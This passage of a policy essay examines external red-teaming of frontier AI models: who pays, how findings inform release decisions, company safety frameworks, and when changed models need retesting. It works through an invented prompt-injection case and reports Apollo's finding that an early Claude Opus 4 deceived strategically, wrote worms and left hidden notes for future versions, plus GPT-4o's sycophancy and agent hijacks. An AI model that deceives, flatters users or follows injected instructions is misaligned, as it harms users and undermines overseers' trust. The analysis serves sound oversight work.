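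A levy can also give new testing organisations a steadier income, which is one purpose of the opt-in fee that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. The levy protects their independence only if the fund's managers, not the developers, choose the tester.

An insurer could pay for a test before agreeing to cover a developer, or charge a lower premium to companies that have had one. It has a financial reason to want an honest answer, since it may have to pay if the model causes harm. But this applies only to losses it might have to cover. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer would pay the same amount for a $1 billion accident as for a $10 billion one, so it may spend little on distinguishing them. A new developer might also face a high premium because it has no record of safe operation.

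For this to work, developers need insurance that covers AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit coverage. They also suggest that public buyers require independent audits, especially for health and defence. A government could then create demand for testing without paying for each test separately, although a developer that doesn't sell to the state could ignore these requirements.

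| Who pays | Effect on small developers | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue | Weak, because the tester may want more work from the client |
| The state | No direct bill | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians |
| A levy on developers | Fair if it follows revenue, heavy if every company pays the same | Fairly strong if a separate body chooses testers |
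| The insurer | Premiums may be high without a safety record | Good for covered losses, poor for harms the policy excludes |

A mix of funding sources could work better than any single one. A compulsory levy based on revenue could pay for a basic test of every covered model, and public money could keep enough experts available for busy periods and classified work. Insurers could order extra tests of the risks they cover. The levy's managers would have to resist pressure from companies for cheaper tests and from testers for more tests.

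### Is the cost really a problem?

There is a good argument that testing frontier models is affordable. Only a few companies train them, and testing one costs very little compared with building it. The April article estimates that training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million. A hypothetical but fairly generous test budget might include $240,000 for 120 expert-days, $100,000 for computing, and $160,000 for facilities, lawyers and the developer's staff. That adds up to $500,000, or between 0.5% and 1% of the training cost. Even a test ten times as expensive would not make a frontier model unaffordable.

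This argument about money holds for major releases by rich companies, but it is weaker for small updates, which may cost much less to make than to test. Twenty tests a year at $500,000 each would cost each developer $10 million.

The argument also applies mainly to the leading companies. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that a single run of one agent benchmark can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. A study that repeats a demanding research benchmark three times on six models could cost more than $150,000. Universities and journalists may therefore be unable to check a company's results even when the company could easily afford the test. Sharing detailed logs would help, because many organisations now pay separately to run the same benchmark on the same model.

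A larger budget also can't quickly produce more experts. SecureBio (2026) describes its part in the EU contract as its second major government award for biological testing, after one from CAISI, so the same nonprofit is supplying expertise to both EU and US authorities. FAR.AI leads the same EU consortium and is also a subcontractor for red-teaming in the lot on harmful manipulation. If Britain, the AI Office and a developer all raise their offers to such groups, salaries will rise before the number of experienced testers does. Higher pay can attract biologists and security specialists from other fields, but they need to learn how to test models. Software can take over some routine attacks, which frees experts for harder work but doesn't remove the need for them.

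A shortage of time is even harder to fix with money. Testers can attack different parts of a model in parallel, but they first have to learn how it works and build their tools, and someone has to confirm a serious finding before the developer acts on it. Hiring twice as many people won't halve the time these steps take. The flaw in Anthropic's newer safeguards took 30 hours to find, which is about four working days for one person.

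Delaying a release may cost the developer far more than the test itself. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, a ten-day delay would postpone $50 million of revenue, a hundred times a hypothetical test budget of $500,000. The company may recover some of this revenue later, but not from customers who chose a competitor in the meantime. It could therefore be willing to pay for the test but still resist giving the testers another week.

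## From test findings to a release decision

When testing ends, the developer has a list of failures, and someone has to decide whether to release the model. The list alone isn't enough to decide this, because testers find failures in every capable model. Whoever decides also has to estimate how much harm the failures would cause in use and compare it with the most harm they are willing to accept, and a red-team report usually includes neither figure.

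Besides releasing or withholding a model, a developer can delay it, limit it to certain customers, remove a feature or strengthen a filter. One finding can justify several of these measures.

### Working one finding through

In an invented example, external testers attack an assistant that reads web pages and sends email for its user. They hide an instruction in a web page, and in 9 of 60 attempts the assistant forwards a private document to a stranger. The developer expects 200 million sessions a year.

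| Step | Question | Estimate | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | How often does the attack work with the filter off? | 15% of attempts | The red-team test |
| Severity | What does one success cost? | One leaked document, $2,000 on average | Judgement, perhaps helped by insurance claims |
| Likelihood in use | How often will the assistant meet such a page? | One session in 10,000, or 20,000 a year | Mostly guesswork before launch |
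| Safeguards | What share of successful attacks does the filter stop? | 90% | A second test with the filter on |
| Remaining risk | How many leaks are left? | 300 a year, costing $600,000 | 20,000 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.90) |
| Threshold | How many leaks are acceptable? | 100 a year | The developer's or regulator's choice |

The assistant exceeds the limit by a factor of three. The developer could improve the filter until it stops about 97% of the attacks, or make the assistant ask permission before it sends anything. The developer could also launch to a tenth of the users, which would cut the expected leaks to 30. The developer can't tell from the testers' report which of these is best.

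The result depends heavily on how often malicious pages turn up, which the testers did not measure. With only 60 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 8% to 26%, which gives roughly 160 to 520 leaks a year, above the limit across the whole range. But if malicious pages turn up in one session in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimate falls to 30 leaks and the assistant passes without any change. A manager who wants to launch can therefore get a pass by adjusting an assumption that nobody can check in advance.

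The filter's 90% block rate is also uncertain, because attackers will adapt to the filter. If it stops only half of their new attacks, the estimate rises to 1,500 leaks.

Measuring severity requires choosing what to count. If 300 leaks cost an average of $2,000 each, all of them could be moderately embarrassing, or 299 could be harmless and one could cost a company $600,000. Both cases would count the same toward a limit on the number of leaks, though the people affected would see them differently.

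### Why companies set limits on ability

This multiplication is much harder for biological weapons. Nobody knows how many people would try to make one with a chatbot's help, or how many of them would fail at a later step. One expert might put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and the same red-team report could be consistent with both estimates.

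Developers of frontier models therefore mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each one. If a model can give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon, for instance, the developer must have strong protections in place before release. The testers' findings help show whether the model has reached the threshold, but someone still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help and "strong" protection.

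Companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management group SaferAI, compared the frameworks of 12 developers. It found no company that stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not specify what chance of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

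Even a numerical threshold may be impossible for a red team to check. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An outside tester with four weeks of access can't measure whether progress continues at that rate for months.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with European and Californian law, describes how test results inform a release decision. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations that can rule out a new level of ability. A high score doesn't prove that the model has reached that level, so the company may then consider expert red-teaming and third-party evaluations. The final determination is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

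OpenAI counts some kinds of uncertainty against the model. It treats the ability that testers find in a single exercise as a minimum, since better tools may reveal more, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous unknown. OpenAI applied this approach to its then-unreleased model Astra on August 7, 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the higher of its two main levels. Reaching this threshold did not prevent Astra's release in early September.

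### Who has the last word

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They graded written commitments, so a company's actual practices may be better or worse than its score suggests.

The frameworks did fairly well at defining how the company decides whether to release a model, with 10 of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They did much worse at defining what outsiders can contribute to that decision. Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described any external check of their safeguards against misuse, and both left such checks to their own discretion. Decision-makers therefore usually receive outside findings as advice.

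An executive usually makes the release decision. At OpenAI, leadership decides and can accept the remaining risk, although a board committee oversees the process and the board can reverse a decision. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have updated their frameworks since this comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists these updates but finds that the new versions sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision authority.

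Anthropic made the largest changes. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

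Anthropic must get an outside review of the report if the report covers a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the risk. It must also get one if the Trust asks. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive has approved the report by then, so the review may come out more than a month after that approval. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier and may eventually require this.

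OpenAI's new framework is less strict about outside input. The company "may" seek it, including independent evaluations and attacks on its safeguards. But it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate". Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, added a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

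Some AI companies have weakened their earlier safety commitments. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to external red-teaming of its safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the August 2025 version. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at specified danger levels. A tester who shows that a model has reached such a level can therefore no longer count on the company to pause development.

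### Findings that arrive too late

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines what happens to findings inside organisations in practice, using interviews with 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. Eleven described red-teaming that started only after the software was built, and four said it came just before release. The researchers call this "the last pass". By that stage, fixing a problem with the basic design may take months, while fixing a filter may take a day.

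One contractor testing weather-forecasting software found a way to pause the sensors that supplied data to the AI system. The defending engineers couldn't repair the flaw because it was part of the system's architecture. Managers had earlier liked the red team's fabricated disaster reports and considered using them in marketing, but they angrily ordered these attacks to stop. Another contractor's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Both red-teamers worked for outsourcing firms, but being outsiders did not protect them from a client's displeasure.

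Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

Other companies accepted the findings but tested only for problems that regulators might punish. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms to see whether it would repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant firm in its industry, because regulators would probably leave it alone. A company with that attitude will run the tests the rules require and ignore any harm the rules don't mention.

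The sample is small and unusual. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Five were university researchers, and only two worked for independent red-teaming companies. The accounts of conflict come mainly from the red-teamers. The study is good evidence that organisations can suppress findings in these ways, but it can't show how often they do, or whether the leading American developers behave similarly. Those developers do share one of the conditions, since they have often given outside testers a week or less with a nearly finished model.

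### Four cases

In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo found that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) adds that the advice covered both internal use and public release. Apollo had seen the model try to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future versions of itself.

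Anthropic printed this criticism in the model's system card and attributed the behaviour largely to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt. It reduced that tendency with further training and released a later version in May. Anthropic had noticed the same weakness in its own tests, so it is hard to tell how much difference Apollo made. Apollo's advice applied to the early version and doesn't show whether Apollo would have approved the released one.

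The essay *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* warns that when an audit turns up many obvious problems, nobody has time to look for the subtle ones, and an obvious problem can be mistaken for the cause of a subtle one. The essay still considers a catastrophe from Claude 4 quite unlikely. But its argument suggests that outside testing is especially valuable after the developer has fixed the first set of flaws, when the least time is usually left for it.

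In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Before the release, automated evaluations and trials with a small share of users gave good results, but some of OpenAI's own expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, so the testers had no score to support their concern. The company went ahead, found that the model was far too eager to please, and withdrew the update within days, as it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

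These testers were employees, but external testers could easily face the same problem. An experienced tester may notice that something is wrong before anyone has built a way to measure it. OpenAI later promised to consider blocking a launch over such qualitative warnings, even when the quantitative results are good.

The third case went more smoothly. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI could take control of the session about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse after UK AISI sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI had early access to the product but did its red-teaming on the released version, so the fixes protected users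 but did not affect the decision to launch.

In the fourth case, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch because UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI then relied on its own evidence to decide that the repair was good enough, without a proper test of the final version by the institute.

In the two security cases, each tester could demonstrate a specific attack, OpenAI could repair the weakness without retraining the whole model, and few people would dispute that it was serious. Apollo's warning and the unease about GPT-4o concerned general tendencies, which are harder to measure and repair. I therefore expect external testing to be better at getting specific security weaknesses fixed than at stopping the release of a model with harmful tendencies. Four cases can't establish this, though, particularly as the companies chose to make them public. A developer that ignored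 a tester and had no accident would have little reason to announce it.

### Washington's decisions in June and July 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to influence release decisions directly. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could offer again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order signed on June 2 had described federal testing as voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

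The government also gained a say in who could use the models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners who received their strongest cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disputed that.

No published test result appears to explain any of these decisions. Anthropic had judged its two models fit for release, and the Commerce Department then decided otherwise. The disagreement could have come from any step between a finding and a decision. Officials may have seen an attack that Anthropic had missed, or agreed with its findings but considered foreign misuse more likely. They may also have trusted the safeguards less or been willing to accept less risk.

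The restoration is just as hard to interpret. Between June 12 and July 1, Anthropic might have improved its safeguards, government testers might have found less danger than they feared, or the two sides might have agreed on new conditions. Other developers would learn something different from each explanation about what they need to do before their next launch. For GPT-5.6, outsiders can't tell whether the release was limited because of a specific finding or to give officials time to look for one.

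Officials could have named the type of risk, the body that tested the models, the length of the tests and the change that made the models acceptable again, even if some of the evidence had to stay secret. In October, according to Conner, it was still unclear which models the government's framework covered and who could see it. Without these facts, neither Congress nor a competitor can judge whether the government treats similar models alike.

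### A fixed pass mark or a judgement

A binding pass mark would avoid much of this uncertainty. Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any model whose safeguards fail in more than 1% of attacks. Every developer would face the same rule and know it in advance, and an executive under pressure to launch couldn't argue for an exception.

But companies would soon learn how to pass. A developer could train its model on the kinds of attack the test uses, choose a tester known for weak attacks, or retake the test until the model passes. If a test consists of 300 attacks and allows three to succeed, a model with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the limit, has about a 15% chance of passing. If the developer can take the test three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 38%. The regulator would have to count every attempt, including those the company doesn't submit.

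A single percentage also treats all failures alike. A model that gives a working recipe for a nerve agent once in 300 attempts would pass, while one that swears at users in 2% of attempts could fail. Separate limits for each kind of harm would solve this, but regulators would need to agree on many more numbers, and there is little evidence for most of them.

Pass marks also become outdated because they depend on a baseline. OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. This keeps the standard from drifting as models improve, but each year it measures less well how much a new model adds to what an attacker can already get. Comparing new models with today's products would measure that better, but it would also let the whole industry become more dangerous in small steps that each look harmless.

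Several companies have clauses of the second kind. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic defends its shift away from unilateral promises by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That problem is real, but as Stelling and colleagues observe, when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

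A stronger argument for discretion is that a fixed rule can make a company spend its best people on a requirement that no longer reduces much risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, welcomes the end of some old requirements that had seemed to distort the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also prefers that a company be honest about its limits rather than make commitments it won't keep. But it warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company discloses about itself.

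The cases above show that discretion has both benefits and risks. OpenAI could have held back the GPT-4o update because experienced people felt uneasy about it, which no pass mark could have required. But discretion also allowed the company to overrule them and release the update.

A regulator could combine the two by delaying the release of a model that fails the pass mark, instead of banning it. The developer could release such a model only after a named executive had explained in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable. Someone with no responsibility for the launch would have to approve the explanation, and the testers would add their own comments. In the email assistant example, the executive would have to defend the estimate that only one session in 10,000 meets a malicious page, and the testers could point out that they had never measured it. The regulator could then reject a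 poor argument.

This would add work, and companies might learn to write standard explanations that reveal little. I still think it is better than either extreme for most risks. A strict pass mark makes more sense for narrow failures with a known fix, such as an old jailbreak that works again after an update, because a developer has little excuse for launching with a weakness it has already fixed.

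### What testers may publish

All of this is easier to check if testers can say what they found. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies, and all of them scored zero on a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Some may allow this in private contracts. But testers can't count on it if the company hasn't promised it, and the public can't tell whether a favourable report is complete.

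Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's criticism of Claude Opus 4. But readers learned of the advice because the company chose to include it in its own document, next to its explanation of why the problem was under control.

Anthropic has since given more freedom to the outside reviewers of its risk reports. They can't publish confidential information, such as a model's architecture or national security matters, but are otherwise free to criticise the report and the company's conduct during the review. They also comment on whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable. These terms apply to people who review a report, so a red team that attacks an unreleased model would need similar terms in its own contract.

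Government testers may have less freedom than private ones. In June 2026, the month of the Anthropic withdrawal, CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its reports on leading models. An independent account of the models' abilities would have been especially useful at that time.

A contract could still give the developer a fixed period to make repairs before publication and let it remove attack instructions and trade secrets. But the contract should not let the developer change the conclusions or delay them indefinitely. A neutral party could settle disputes about what is too sensitive to publish. The tester should always be free to disclose the advice it gave, the version it tested and whether it tested the final one.

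## Deciding when a changed model must be tested again

A test result describes one version of a system at one time. After release, the developer may retrain the model, replace a filter or connect a new tool. Outside the company, users build new scaffolding that lets the model finish tasks it failed in the test, or pay for more computing. In UK AISI's hacking tests, more computing alone turned some failures into successes. Attackers also learn from one another, so safeguards can become less effective even if the developer changes nothing.

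Which old test results still hold depends on whether the developer changed the model itself or the product around it. Retraining changes the weights, so it can affect anything the testers measured, and sometimes behavior they didn't measure, as when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A new filter doesn't change the weights, so if testers measured the model's knowledge of pathogens with the filters off, that result still holds, but the share of attacks that got past the old filter is out of date. A new tool doesn't change the weights either, but it lets the model do new things and gives attackers new ways to reach it.

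### Three triggers and what they miss

California and Illinois both require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* doesn't define the phrase, and the Illinois act doesn't include it in its definitions. Both laws instead require large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial.

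OpenAI's framework lists events that would make the company update its European reports, such as further training that materially changes a model's abilities.

The state trigger can easily miss gradual change. Suppose a developer makes twenty small updates in a year, and each raises the success rate of one attack by half a percentage point. No single update looks substantial, but the rate climbs from 2% to 12%. Comparing each update with the last externally tested version, rather than with the previous update, would catch this. The trigger may also miss changes to the product, because adding a filter or tool may not count as modifying the model. It doesn't cover new scaffolding or new attacks, because the developer deploys nothing new in those cases.

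The EU Code has a more detailed trigger. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The Code gives five examples:

- A condition that the company itself listed as invalidating its case has come about.
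- The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per task. Affordances are what the model's set-up allows it to do.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

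If the developer deliberately causes the change, it must finish a new risk assessment before customers get the changed version. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish one. The new assessment can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so outside evaluators may not have to repeat everything.

This covers every kind of ageing described above, but only if the developer notices the change and considers it material. If criminals keep an attack to themselves, the developer has no grounds for an update. Much also depends on what counts as "material", because the European Commission's guidelines, which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes, treat all later development from the same initial training run as part of the same model. A heavily retrained version may therefore never count as a new model.

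METR's template for developers adds triggers that are easier to check. During development, the company would run quick evaluations each time effective compute doubled, after each later phase of training, and before it gave the model new tools or gave more teams access to it. A short training run could weaken the model's refusals without doubling effective compute, but the rule about training phases would still require an evaluation.

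The third kind of trigger is a fixed interval. Under the Code, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If a change comes at a random point in that period, the next update is three months away on average. Developers are exempt if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will launch in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. Under the first exemption, an unchanged model can go without an update even if attackers have become much better at breaking it, unless the developer recognises this as a reason to update early. Once a better model launches, the older one may no longer be among the company's most capable, in which case the interval stops applying even if millions of people still use it.

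OpenAI's version of the first exemption is looser than the Code's. OpenAI considers a six-month update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and doesn't mention tendencies or affordances. A model that gained a tool but no new abilities could therefore go without a scheduled update, although OpenAI separately promises an update if a new integration materially increases risk.

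The states' yearly requirements apply to paperwork. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, and the annual audit in Illinois checks compliance but doesn't require anyone to red-team the model again.

### A new filter in April and web access in May

In a hypothetical example, outside testers make 300 attempts to jailbreak a chatbot in March, and six succeed (2%). With the safeguards off, the model gives a little information about dangerous pathogens but can't break into any of the testers' practice networks. The developer, which has signed the Code, launches the chatbot in Europe and California that month as its most capable model. It replaces the filter in April and lets the chatbot read web pages in May, without ever retraining the model.

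| Trigger | Does the March result count after the new filter? | Does it count after web access? |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially modified" model (California) | Probably, because the model is the same | Probably, unless the developer's framework treats a new tool as a substantial modification |
| Material change (EU Code) | Yes, if the new filter is at least as strong; otherwise perhaps not | Only in part, if the change is material; the developer then needs a new assessment before launching web access |
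| Six-month update (EU Code) | Yes, until September | Yes, until September, four months after the change |

On technical grounds, the findings about the model's knowledge and hacking ability still hold after April, but the 2% describes a filter that is no longer in use. If the developer repeated the 300 attempts and only one succeeded, that would show that the new filter stops almost all of the old attacks, but not how well it resists adaptive attacks like those in Nasr and colleagues' study.

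After May, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page. Nobody tried this in March because the chatbot couldn't read web pages, so the attack's success rate is unknown. The earlier ability results may also be too low, since the model can now look up what it doesn't know.

The developer could have avoided much of the argument by stating in March that its case for release assumed no web access. Under the Code, adding web access would then have met one of the company's own listed conditions. A certificate could work the same way, naming the model version, the filter and the permitted tools, and lapsing if any of them changed. An expiry date would also be useful, because attackers can improve even if the product stays the same. But a certificate tied to every detail would lapse with each minor filter update, so it would have to specify which changes need only a quick check.

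### The "similarly safe or safer" exception

The Code lets a developer skip some of this work when a model closely resembles a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models.

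The new model then has to meet three conditions, which the developer checks separately for each systemic risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
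3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The exception can also apply to an updated version, with the old version as its reference. The chatbot with the April filter might qualify. The May version would probably fail the third condition for cyberattacks, because web access is a known difference that could make it more dangerous.

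The exception is most useful for a family of models. Suppose a company trains a large, a medium and a small model on similar data, and an outside test takes 30 expert-days for each of the Code's four risks. Testing all three models would take 360 expert-days. If the large model goes through the full process and the other two qualify for the exception by comparison with it, outside testing takes only 120. If the company trained the small model especially for programming and that model beats the large one on a hacking benchmark, it loses the exception for cyberattacks but can keep it for the other three risks, which brings the total to 150.

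For each risk where a model qualifies as similarly safe, the developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-month updates. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the report on a similarly safe model either. The developer must still run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

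The exception makes sense when qualified testers are scarce, since a smaller model from the same family will often be less capable. But models with similar benchmark scores can have different weaknesses. Two models that each answer 60 out of 100 hacking questions correctly may share as few as 20 correct answers (60 + 60 − 100). One could be good at finding flaws in websites and the other at writing malware. Scores also vary by chance. With independent samples of 100 questions, two equally capable models can differ by about 14 percentage points within the usual 95% range. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors, but doesn't specify how wide.

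A larger problem is that ability benchmarks don't measure how well a model resists attack. The small model might contain less information about pathogens than the large one but reveal it much more readily. The third condition covers differences in safeguards, but only those the developer knows about or has reason to suspect. An outside red team might find the others, but the exception removes the requirement to hire one. The exception also removes outside evaluators' right to free access after release, when they might catch problems missed earlier. A cheap precaution would be to test each smaller model with the attacks that worked on the large one.

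Small increases could also accumulate if each exempt model became the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment and an exempt model has skipped parts of it. It would help if the AI Office confirmed this reading.

If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because of a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. During that time, the smaller models could stay on the market without an outside test.

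A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, has a looser exception. Certain requirements don't apply if the developer foresees no "material difference" in abilities or critical risks between the model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. The exception itself doesn't require a benchmark comparison.

### What continues between tests

Outsiders can keep looking for flaws after a formal test ends. Samwald and colleagues list bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and public leaderboards among the ways to monitor a released model. Unless the exception applies, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model for this purpose.

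The Code protects these evaluators in ways that many earlier contracts may not have. The company can't train its models on their test data without permission. It also can't retaliate against them for their tests or publications if they follow rules such as not misusing confidential user data. It must have a public procedure for disclosing flaws, and it can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

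Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want standardised flaw reports, which would make problems easier for a company to reproduce and rank. They also want disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and give researchers legal protection, and a way to share reports with everyone a flaw may affect. Sharing matters for retesting because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, and the other companies can respond only if they see the report.

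Incident reports cover harm that has already happened, and their deadlines vary. Developers have 15 days to report in California, according to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Wilson Sonsini. Signatories to the EU Code have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

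Illinois defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A researcher's discovery of a jailbreak that works on every dangerous request would reveal a serious flaw, but it would not be a reportable incident if nobody had used the jailbreak to cause harm. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but officials must review only the reports from developers and "may" review the others.

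A report also doesn't necessarily lead to a new test. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss can be grounds for reassessing a model, even if the incident involved a similar model from another company. The Illinois reporting rules don't link incidents to reassessment, so a developer could report an incident on time and keep relying on its old test result. A retesting rule could fix this by requiring the developer to explain, for each serious flaw or incident, which earlier results it still relies on and why.

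### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model without the developer's filters, train away its refusals or connect it to any tool. A certificate for the original version is therefore weak evidence about a modified copy, and the copy's owner may not mention the changes.

Retesting an open model is also less useful because the developer can't force anyone to install a fix. If a new test finds a dangerous weakness in a closed model, the developer can change the filter or switch the model off for everyone. With an open model, it can publish a repaired version and remove the old download, but existing copies will keep working. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither can retrieve those copies.

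State law doesn't solve this either. In Illinois, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy, so publishing a frontier model's weights requires a transparency report. But the developer doesn't have to report again when another party retrains a copy. It is unclear whether that party counts as a frontier developer, because the state's act counts the computing used for both the original training and later modifications but doesn't specify who is responsible when two parties did the work.

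Most of the testing therefore has to happen before the weights are public. The Code requires safeguards that are robust enough for the planned release, including against attacks such as retraining. It also suggests offering access through an API before publishing the weights. During that period, while the model can still be withdrawn, a developer could let outsiders attack it and retrain it as a later user might.

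If an open model still lacks a dangerous ability after testers have tried hard to train it in, that result should stay valid longer than one that depends on the model refusing requests. It will still go out of date, because someone may find a better method or spend more on training. The model's certificate should therefore state how much effort the testers put into modifying the model, and buyers should treat the certificate's expiry as a warning, since it can't take the model out of use.

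One clear advantage of open weights for testers is that anyone who keeps a copy of the original file can repeat an old test on the same version years later, with full white-box access and without asking the developer. Outsiders may therefore discover that a certificate is wrong more easily for an open model than for a closed one, although it is much harder for anyone to act on the discovery.

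## Ways to cover more models with limited testers

In the earlier invented example, testing 40 major releases a year at 120 expert-days each took 4,800 expert-days. A regime that has to cover hundreds of models with the same staff can spend less time on each one or test only a few of them. It can also give part of the work to software, volunteers or the developers' own employees. Governments and researchers have tried all of these. It helps to compare them by how many models each can cover, what each fails to find, who has to trust whom, and how good the evidence for each is.

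### China's question banks and pass marks

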